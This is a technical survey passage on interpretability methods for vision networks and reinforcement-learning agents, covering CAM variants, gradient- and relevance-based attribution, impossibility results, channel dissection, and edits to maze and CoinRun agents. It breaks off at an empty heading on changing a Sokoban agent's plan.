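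Finer-CAM changes only the target, so it works with Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM. It needs no picture of the rival class, since the classifier already has weights for it. Eshghi and colleagues report that it improved localisation on photographs of birds and cars. The map can change with the choice of rival, and they note that the method works best when the rival looks similar.

Cai derived a related result for Grad-CAM maps that explain a class's probability instead of its score. If $M_k$ is the map for the score of class $k$ before the ReLU, and $p_k$ is the probability of that class, the map for the probability of class $c$ is

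$$p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(M_c - M_k)$$

This compares the class with all its rivals at once, giving more weight to the more likely ones. It fails when the network is almost certain. For a photograph that a ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, every $p_k$ in the sum was close to zero, and the map failed to highlight the animal. To avoid this, Cai adds the class score to the logarithm of the probability.

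### Why a single ranking misleads

Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on these methods and concluded that they can't be ranked on a single dimension, because they often measure different things. Grad-CAM estimates how a score responds to slight changes in each channel. Score-CAM estimates which parts of the image are enough to maintain the score. FAM explains the list of features that a network computes for an image, for tasks that have no class score to explain, such as recognising a person who was not in the training data. A ranking by overlap with human-drawn boxes could put Eigen-CAM above all of these, even though Eigen-CAM doesn't use the network's decision.

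Technical details can also change how methods that answer the same question rank against each other. XGrad-CAM averages a channel's gradients, giving more weight to the cells where the channel is more active. When the maps are taken just before ResNet-50's global average pooling, they are identical to Grad-CAM's, and masking the image with them lowers the network's confidence by 13.8% on average. When Cai took the maps from the last convolution, before normalisation and ReLU, the average drop was 16.9% for Grad-CAM and 40.0% for XGrad-CAM. A likely reason is that XGrad-CAM divides by the channel's average value, which can be close to zero before a ReLU removes the negative values.

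Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCAM*, also found that how well a method performs depends on the image, the class and the network. They therefore add up the maps from several methods and keep only the pixels with the highest values. In one example, 11 methods scored between −0.101 and 0.172 on a test that blurs the most and least highlighted pixels, while the combined map scored 0.393. They chose the combined map's threshold to maximise this score, which biases the comparison in its favour. The combined map is also hard to interpret, because adding an Eigen-CAM map to a Grad-CAM map mixes the dominant pattern in the picture with the support for one class.

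## Tracing a score back to individual pixels

Tracing the class score back through every layer to the input gives a map with the same resolution as the input image, and it avoids the assumption that each grid cell describes the patch beneath it. But the map depends on how the method handles each layer, and some popular methods handle the layers in a way that produces nearly the same map for every class.

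### The gradient as a map of sensitivity

The simplest pixel-level map shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by comparison with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, but near a particular image $x_0$ its score is approximately

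$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + \sum_i g_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x_0}$$

so the gradient $g_i$ plays the part of the weight. In a colour photograph each pixel has three gradients, and Simonyan and his co-authors used the one with the largest absolute value.

The gradient map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly. These are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score. If the score is $10x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 5$, the second pixel supplies the entire score, but the first is ten times brighter in the map.

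Pixel gradients had a localisation error of 46.4% in the ImageNet comparison with class activation mapping, but that figure also depends on a segmentation step. Simonyan and colleagues expected the map to pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, and a standard segmentation algorithm filled in the rest. Some of the accuracy therefore came from objects having different colours from their surroundings.

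### One ReLU under three rules

Two later methods produce much cleaner pictures than the gradient. Zeiler and Fergus developed deconvolutional networks to find out what excites individual feature maps (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). Springenberg and colleagues followed with guided backpropagation in 2014. Both methods treat convolutions and max pooling exactly as the gradient does. A convolution passes the signal back through the same filter, flipped, and a max-pooling layer sends the signal back to the position that held the largest value.

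The three methods differ only in how they pass a signal backward through a ReLU. The gradient method passes the signal from the layer above if the ReLU's input was positive, because otherwise a small change in that input has no effect. A deconvolutional network passes the signal if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the input. Guided backpropagation passes it only if both are positive.

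| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −2 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation drops negative signals, so evidence against a class can't cancel evidence for it. Suppose two hidden units both copy the same bright pixel. The "dog" score is the first unit minus the second, and the "cat" score is the second minus the first. The units cancel, so neither score depends on the pixel and its gradient is 0. For "dog", guided backpropagation passes the positive signal through the first unit and blocks the negative signal at the second, so the pixel gets a value of 1. For "cat" it does the reverse, and the pixel again gets a value of 1 even though it affects neither score.

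### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation can return approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Their theorem applies to an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, provided the network has enough filters and its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero.

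The proof follows one patch $y$ of the image. Each filter $w_i$ that responds to the patch adds a copy of itself to the map, multiplied by its weight $v_i$ in the class score if that weight is positive:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

The last factor is 1 if the filter responded and 0 otherwise. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond to the patch all point at least slightly towards it. When the method adds them up, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, leaving a scaled copy of the patch. The factors $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)$ are never negative and don't depend on the filters, so they affect only the scale. The class enters the formula only through these factors, which is why it makes no difference.

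With the plain gradient, the weights $v_i$ keep their signs, so the copies cancel and leave random noise. A deconvolutional network also gives noise, because it includes the filters that did not respond. But if the convolutional network has a max-pooling layer, the pooling mostly selects positions where a filter responded, so the deconvolutional network also redraws the image.

Small filters make this possible without an enormous number of channels. Nie and his co-authors estimate that 3×3 filters over three colours need at most on the order of 1,000 channels to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units.

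Training changes the picture that guided backpropagation produces, but the picture apparently still doesn't depend on the class. Learned filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so the method redraws only the parts of the image that activate them. Nie and colleagues argue that the class doesn't matter in a trained VGG-16 because all the units in its first fully connected layer send back nearly the same picture. This argument is much weaker than the theorem. They support it with histograms of the weights of two units, but two units can have similar histograms even if their large weights are on different inputs.

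The experiments are more convincing. One experiment compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The maps differed far less for guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks than for the gradient, in both trained and untrained versions of VGG-16. In another, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda made the network call it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. This is strong evidence that guided backpropagation doesn't explain the classification. It's weaker evidence that the gradient does, because two patterns of noise would also differ greatly.

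### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives an estimate of what the pixel contributed:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. HiResCAM applies the same formula to the last grid of features. For the score $10x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 5$, it gives 0 and 5, which are the amounts the two inputs add to the score. In a network without biases, made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the values for all the pixels add up to the class score.

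Gradient times input still fails where the score has levelled off. If the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, as in the earlier example of a decisive cell left blank, a pixel with a value of 2 receives an attribution of zero because the gradient there is zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this saturation by averaging gradients over a series of images. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and gradually fades in the real image $x$. The value for pixel $i$ is

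$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the total change in $x$, which is 2, gives 1, the actual change in the output.

The values add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral in separate steps, so completeness can be used to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference.

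Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, suppose a score equals the smaller of two values, which are both 0 at the baseline and 1 and 3 in the actual input. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first value, because it is the smaller one throughout the fade. The Shapley value changes the values from baseline to actual one at a time and averages the credit over both orders. The score rises only at the second change, so each value gets half. Both divisions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and his co-authors concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

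The map also depends on the baseline. Suppose a score equals $1 - x$, where $x$ is a pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a darker pixel gives a higher score. If the pixel is black, a black baseline assigns it a value of 0, because there is no difference to explain, while a white baseline assigns it 1. A map with a black baseline can therefore leave out the black fur that identified a dog. The developers recommend a baseline that contains no signal and scores close to zero, but more than one image can meet that description. They write that noise would also work, though black may give cleaner edges.

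Sundararajan and his co-authors relied on axioms because they could not devise an experiment that separated errors in the attribution from errors in the network or the effects of unnatural test images. Their evidence on photographs consists of examples. In one retinal scan, integrated gradients highlighted a few spots that appeared to be lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. The method also helped them find a fault in a chemistry network. Atoms bonded to different neighbours had received identical values because part of the network was not combining information as intended.

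They also claimed that the straight path from baseline to image was the only one that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives new sets of axioms that single out the method. Researchers are still studying other paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that every path satisfies completeness, so completeness can't show which path is best.

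### Noise in deep networks

Pixel gradients look increasingly random in deeper networks. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the space of possible images, and its gradient jumps at the boundaries between them, where a ReLU switches on or off. Adding layers creates more of these boundaries, so two nearly identical photographs can have very different gradients. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that gradients increasingly resemble white noise as depth increases, although the shortcuts in a ResNet greatly reduce the effect. According to Draelos and Carin, in practice this noise prevents pixel-level maps from being specific to a class.

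A small ripple in the score is enough to cause the problem. The function $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ never strays more than 0.1 from a straight line with a slope of 1, yet its gradient swings between −4 and 6. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise $\varepsilon_m$ added:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \varepsilon_m)}{\partial x_i}$$

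For the rippled function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average gradient of almost exactly 1. SmoothGrad can't help with saturation when the flat region is wider than the noise. In the earlier example, the gradient changes only if $x$ falls from 2 to below 1, which noise of this size would almost never cause.

### Passing the score back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, sends the score itself backwards instead of a gradient. Each unit holds a share of the score, called its relevance, and divides it among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input $j$ has the value $h_j$ and reaches unit $i$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, its relevance is

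$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij} h_j}{\sum_k w_{ik} h_k}\, R_i$$

For example, a unit with a relevance of 4 and contributions of 6 and −2 passes back 6 and −2.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note that for networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input. Popular variants produce cleaner maps by counting only positive contributions, so the unit in the example passes back 4 and 0. These variants have a drawback similar to that of guided backpropagation, but for a different mathematical reason.

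Suppose a layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right, while the second passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. Let the "dog" score start entirely in the first unit and the "cat" score entirely in the second. After one layer, the left unit holds 70% of the "dog" relevance and 40% of the "cat" relevance. After five layers with the same proportions, it holds 57.2% and 57.0%, so the repeated mixing has almost erased the difference between the classes. Sixt and his co-authors proved that, under mild conditions, any long chain of non-negative mixing steps converges to a single pattern, and the starting point changes only its scale.

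Sixt and colleagues also checked how quickly this happens in real networks. For 200 images, they replaced the relevance near the output with two sets of random numbers and compared the resulting patterns near the input. For nearly all the modified rules, the two patterns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical apart from scale. The plain rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative relevance interact, did not have this problem. They suggest that few people noticed the problem because most images in the standard datasets show only one class of object, so people don't see the map fail to switch from one object to another.

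A common remedy is to use the plain rule in the fully connected layers and a modified rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, choosing a different class can then brighten or darken broad areas of the map but can't change which details appear within them. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation picture by an enlarged Grad-CAM map, has the same limitation. Its class information comes almost entirely from the coarse Grad-CAM map, even though the fine detail makes the result look like a precise explanation.

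Relevance can also depend on how someone wrote the network. Sundararajan and his co-authors constructed two networks that give the same output for every input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Two networks that compute the same function both output 1 for inputs of 3 and 1. If biases receive no share of the relevance, the inputs get 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only gradients of the overall function.

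### Covering parts of the image

Other methods change the image and watch the score, without using gradients or anything else inside the network. Occlusion does this with one patch at a time. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, hides many random parts at once. In its simplest form, each of $N$ masks $M_m$ has the value 1 where the image $I$ stays visible and 0 where it is hidden, and each pixel has a probability $p$ of being visible. The map is

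$$\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{m=1}^{N} S_c(I \odot M_m)\, M_m(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. With enough masks, this is the average score over those that leave pixel $x$ visible.

RISE can detect evidence that occlusion misses. Suppose a photograph has three patches, and the score is 1 if either of the first two is visible and 0 otherwise. Covering any single patch leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives all three a value of zero. If RISE shows each patch half the time, the average score is 1 when the first patch is visible, 1 when the second is, and 0.75 when the third is. RISE therefore ranks the first two above the third, but it still gives the irrelevant third patch a high value, so RISE values are meaningful only relative to others in the same map.

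Choosing what to put in place of the hidden pixels is difficult. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares and noise create sharp edges, which may resemble features of some class, while blurring may not remove the information because modern networks handle blurred images well. Their method, FAME, avoids fixed patches. To explain a class instead of a single cell, it changes the pixels to lower the class score. They report that it highlights important regions at least as well as competing methods. But such changes, like adversarial attacks, can lower a score without removing the object that caused it, so the pixels that lower the score most easily may not be the ones that produced it.

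### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two common conclusions are unsafe for a large group of methods: that a positive value means increasing the feature would raise the score, and that a value of zero means changing it would do nothing. The group includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

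Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness has the same meaning as before, except that the baseline may be an average over many images. Linearity here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes under consideration.
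- The family of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose three networks have scores that depend only on one pixel, whose brightness is 0.8 and whose baseline is 0. By completeness, the pixel's attribution must equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0.

| Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | As the pixel gets slightly brighter, the score | Value given to the pixel |
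|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Rises | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Falls | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Rises | 0 |

The first two networks have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. The first and third can behave identically near 0.8 but have different attributions because their scores differ at the distant baseline.

Now suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, by applying some rule to the attributions. For every such rule, the theorem states that

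$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the second. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin flip has 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem shows that integrated gradients values alone can't guarantee a correct prediction of what a change to the image would do. The guarantee fails because it has to hold for every model in the family, including ones that training might never produce. The theorem therefore doesn't show that integrated gradients is usually wrong about trained networks. The values still add up to the difference from the baseline.

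Bilodeau and his co-authors also trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the image) all predicted the effects about as well as guessing, although the last three sometimes did much better on tables of data. The image test is severe, since changing one pixel barely affects most classifiers and people usually read heat maps by region. The results give little reason to trust a heat map's values at individual pixels, but they don't measure how well the map identifies a whole object.

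The plain gradient is still guaranteed to show whether a sufficiently small change matters, as long as the gradient exists. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a precise question directly on the network, such as whether changing the pixels of a ten-pixel watermark by 5% affects the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs of the network would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach can't produce a map of a whole photograph.

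*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking that orders every pair of features can be both faithful to each model and stable across models. Equally good models can rely on different features in such a pair, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model, while a stable one has to stay the same. A computer has checked the proof. The paper's worked cases are decision-tree ensembles and simple regression models, but neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so retraining an image classifier could change which of them a map highlights without making the classifier any better or worse.

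## Reading and changing what single channels locate

The heat maps described so far divide a class score among cells or pixels. The same grids can show what a single channel responds to, wherever it appears in the image. Researchers can change the channel's value in a chosen cell and watch what the network does. Much of this work is on networks that play simple games, where each cell corresponds to part of a maze or board and changes in behaviour are easy to see.

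### Matching channels to labelled objects

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well each channel's activity overlaps with things that people have labelled. They merged several datasets into a collection called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels are outlines that mark exactly which pixels show the concept. For each channel, the method has five steps:

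1. Run every image through the network and keep the channel's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's values exceed, counting every cell in every image.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, placing each cell's value at the centre of its receptive field.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map is above the threshold.
5. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels for every concept.

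If $M_k(i)$ is the set of pixels marked for channel $k$ in image $i$, and $L_c(i)$ is the set labelled with concept $c$, the score is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_i |M_k(i) \cap L_c(i)|}{\sum_i |M_k(i) \cup L_c(i)|}$$

The score is the area the two sets share divided by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over all the images. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If a channel scores above 0.04 for several concepts, they keep the one with the highest score.

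The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a channel marks 5,000 pixels in total and lamps cover 10,000, the channel counts as a lamp detector when just 577 of its pixels, about 12%, fall on lamps. But for concepts that fill much of the picture, the threshold can be impossible to reach. A channel marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a concept covers more than 12.5%, the channel scores below 0.04 even when every pixel it marks falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank against each other.

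To check the labels, raters viewed the image regions that most strongly activated each channel of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 channels had a human-written description that raters had agreed with. For these channels, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early channels detect. The method can only choose from the labels it has. For example, it labelled one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

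Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are the right thing to examine. They used a random rotation to replace the 256 channels with 256 weighted mixtures of them. The mixtures contain the same information, so a network that first reversed the rotation would make the same predictions. But 80% fewer different concepts had a detector. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual channels, although classifying the scenes didn't require this.

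A high score doesn't show that the network uses the channel, because a channel can be active over lamps in every photograph and have almost no effect on the decision.

### Concepts that combine several channels

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for concepts made up of several channels. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the method, it splits a network in two at a layer whose values are never negative, such as one that follows a ReLU. It then approximates that layer's activations as sums of a few recurring combinations of channels, each of which is a candidate concept. The amount of each combination can't be negative either, so concepts can add to each other but not cancel. If a concept seems to mix several things, the method can break it down into sub-concepts.

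CRAFT estimates how much each concept matters to the class, then draws a map for each concept by applying an ordinary attribution method to the amount of that concept instead of to the class score. The amounts come from an optimisation rather than a simple formula, so CRAFT computes their gradients by implicit differentiation.

In Fel and colleagues' example, a ResNet-50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map shows where the support for "shovel" came from. CRAFT's maps showed two concepts and where each appeared. The researchers interpreted the concepts as "dirt" and "ski pants", which are both common in photographs of shovels. Ski pants are common there because people often wear them to clear snow. Someone else might have interpreted the "ski pants" pattern more broadly, for example as thick, creased fabric.

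### Heat maps of agents and the stories built on them

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions in an environment, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made heat maps for agents that play video games from the images on the screen. They used the maps to study what strong agents attend to and whether they make decisions for the right reasons. Their method is a form of occlusion that blurs each small region of the screen instead of covering it.

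People often use these maps to support explanations of the agent's strategy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used heat maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

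Atrey and colleagues found that a well-known explanation of how agents play Breakout was wrong as a general claim. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, and the heat map can be bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers tested this in a version of the game that let them rearrange the objects. They mirrored the bricks from left to right, both alone and together with the ball and paddle, and shifted the bricks sideways by different distances. The bright region did not reliably follow the tunnel, so the presence of a tunnel was not enough to explain the brightness. The agent might still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them.

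Moving objects in the game tests an explanation of the agent's behaviour more directly than blurring pixels, which creates screens the game could never show. Changing values inside the network can also test an explanation. If a channel carries a goal's location to later layers, raising its value in one cell should send the agent to the matching place. If the agent goes somewhere else, that is evidence against the explanation. A heat map alone doesn't provide such a prediction. The edit also tests whether a cell stands for a particular place, which shouldn't be assumed because receptive fields in deep networks are so large.

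### Making an agent blind to an obstacle

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) combined heat maps with edits to a network. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the end. The agent's network has five convolutional layers and no memory, so it chooses each action from a single image. It also outputs a value, which estimates the agent's chance of completing the level, with a slight discount for delay.

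The researchers applied integrated gradients to the third convolutional layer, with a baseline of zero, to divide the value among its channels and cells. They then grouped the results into a few features, most of which were close to single channels. The images that activated each feature most suggested that different features detected coins, enemies and buzzsaws. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching character activated the buzzsaw feature.

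To test the buzzsaw feature, Hilton and colleagues removed it from the input of the next layer. If $v$ is the feature's direction, meaning the list of weights it gives to the 32 channels, they multiplied the next layer's filters by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\|v\|^2}$$

This removes only the part of each cell's activation that points along $v$. Since $v$ was nearly a single channel, the edit was almost the same as disconnecting that channel everywhere. They did the same for enemies moving left and tested each network on 10,000 levels.

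| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits did what the researchers had predicted and had little effect on other kinds of failure. Collisions with right-moving enemies also increased, which may be because enemies can change direction. But removing the buzzsaw feature increased failures by only 39% as much as making buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before other abilities suffered, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

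A channel's meaning can also depend on position. The game displays the character's speed as shades of grey in the top-left corner of the image, and the coin feature responded strongly to a white square there as well as to coins elsewhere. Because the network ends in fully connected layers, it can use the same channel to read speed in that corner and detect coins in the rest of the image.

Hilton and colleagues found clear features only when they trained the network on many different levels. Two researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels, and on average they considered 20% interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new levels that the agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%. The ratings were subjective, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher considered 52.5% of the features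 interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, and they describe the link between varied training and interpretable features as "highly unproven".

### Channels that follow a piece of cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited the values of individual cells in a network with 15 convolutional layers, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 block of squares in the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent could still find its way, but it sometimes headed for the corner instead of the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

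Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent looking only for the quickest route would ignore that distance, so the choice seems to depend partly on how close the cheese looks in the image.

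A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels on a 16×16 grid. The researchers placed the cheese in different parts of the same maze and looked at the feature maps. In 11 channels, the positive values moved with the cheese.

They then tested these channels by replacing their feature maps with ones from another maze. If the channels hold only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed 11% of the time when the positions matched and 40% when they differed. An advantage of this kind of swap is that the network could produce the new values by itself, although they may not fit the rest of the maze.

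A stricter comparison gave weaker evidence. The researchers measured the average change in the action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a greater effect when the cheese had moved. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing them changed the agent's behaviour more than replacing random channels did, so they probably also hold other information about the maze. The averages are small partly because they include many squares where the cheese's position has little effect on the next move.

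### Moving the goal inside the network

Mini and colleagues next set one cell of channel 55 to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited cell instead of to the real cheese, so later layers must use activity in that cell as information about that part of the maze.

The edit did not work everywhere. To measure its success, the researchers removed the cheese, made each square of the maze the target in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the shortest path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they set one cell in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. These figures are average probabilities for a single step, not rates of reaching the target. If each correct step had a probability of 0.647, the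 agent would take ten correct steps in a row only 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also locate the cheese in ways the researchers had not found. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. The researchers had tuned the sizes of the edits to work well, so the results show what a well-chosen edit can do.

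The edits help explain why the agent pursues the wrong goal. When Mini and colleagues swapped in feature maps from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to where the cheese had been in that maze. When the maps came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored that location and headed for the corner, just as it often ignored real cheese there. This suggests that the network locates the cheese even when the agent heads for the corner, but that later layers don't always act on this information. Someone who saw the cheese highlighted in a heat map of this agent could easily conclude that cheese was its goal.

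In another experiment, the researchers recorded the whole layer's activations with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to move towards the cheese at the fork. Adding the difference did not make it more likely to, so an edit can work in one direction without its opposite working. A difference calculated in one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This limit makes sense if the information is tied to particular cells.

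### Reading planned moves from single cells

A cell can hold information about what the agent will do later, as well as about goals and obstacles visible in the image. Researchers have studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) networks play it well. The version in these studies has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Its grids have one cell for each square of the board.

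In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never). Another probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The correct answers depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers let it finish each level before labelling the earlier positions.

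Each probe read only the 32 numbers in the cell for that square and had 160 weights, too few to work out a plan by itself. The researchers also trained similar probes on the board itself. Because the correct answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes with macro F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and gives each of the five answers equal weight. The probes that read the network's cells scored far higher than those that read the board.

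Bush and colleagues then let the probes read a 3×3 patch instead of one cell. This greatly improved the probes that read the board but barely improved those that read the network, so the planned move for a square is stored mainly in that square's own cell. The experiment tested an assumption behind most heat maps, that information stays in its place on the grid.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on another DRC and tested them on harder puzzles. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When the researchers made the agent wait at the start of a level, the predictions became longer and more accurate, as expected if the network uses the extra time to improve a plan.

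### Changing the plan

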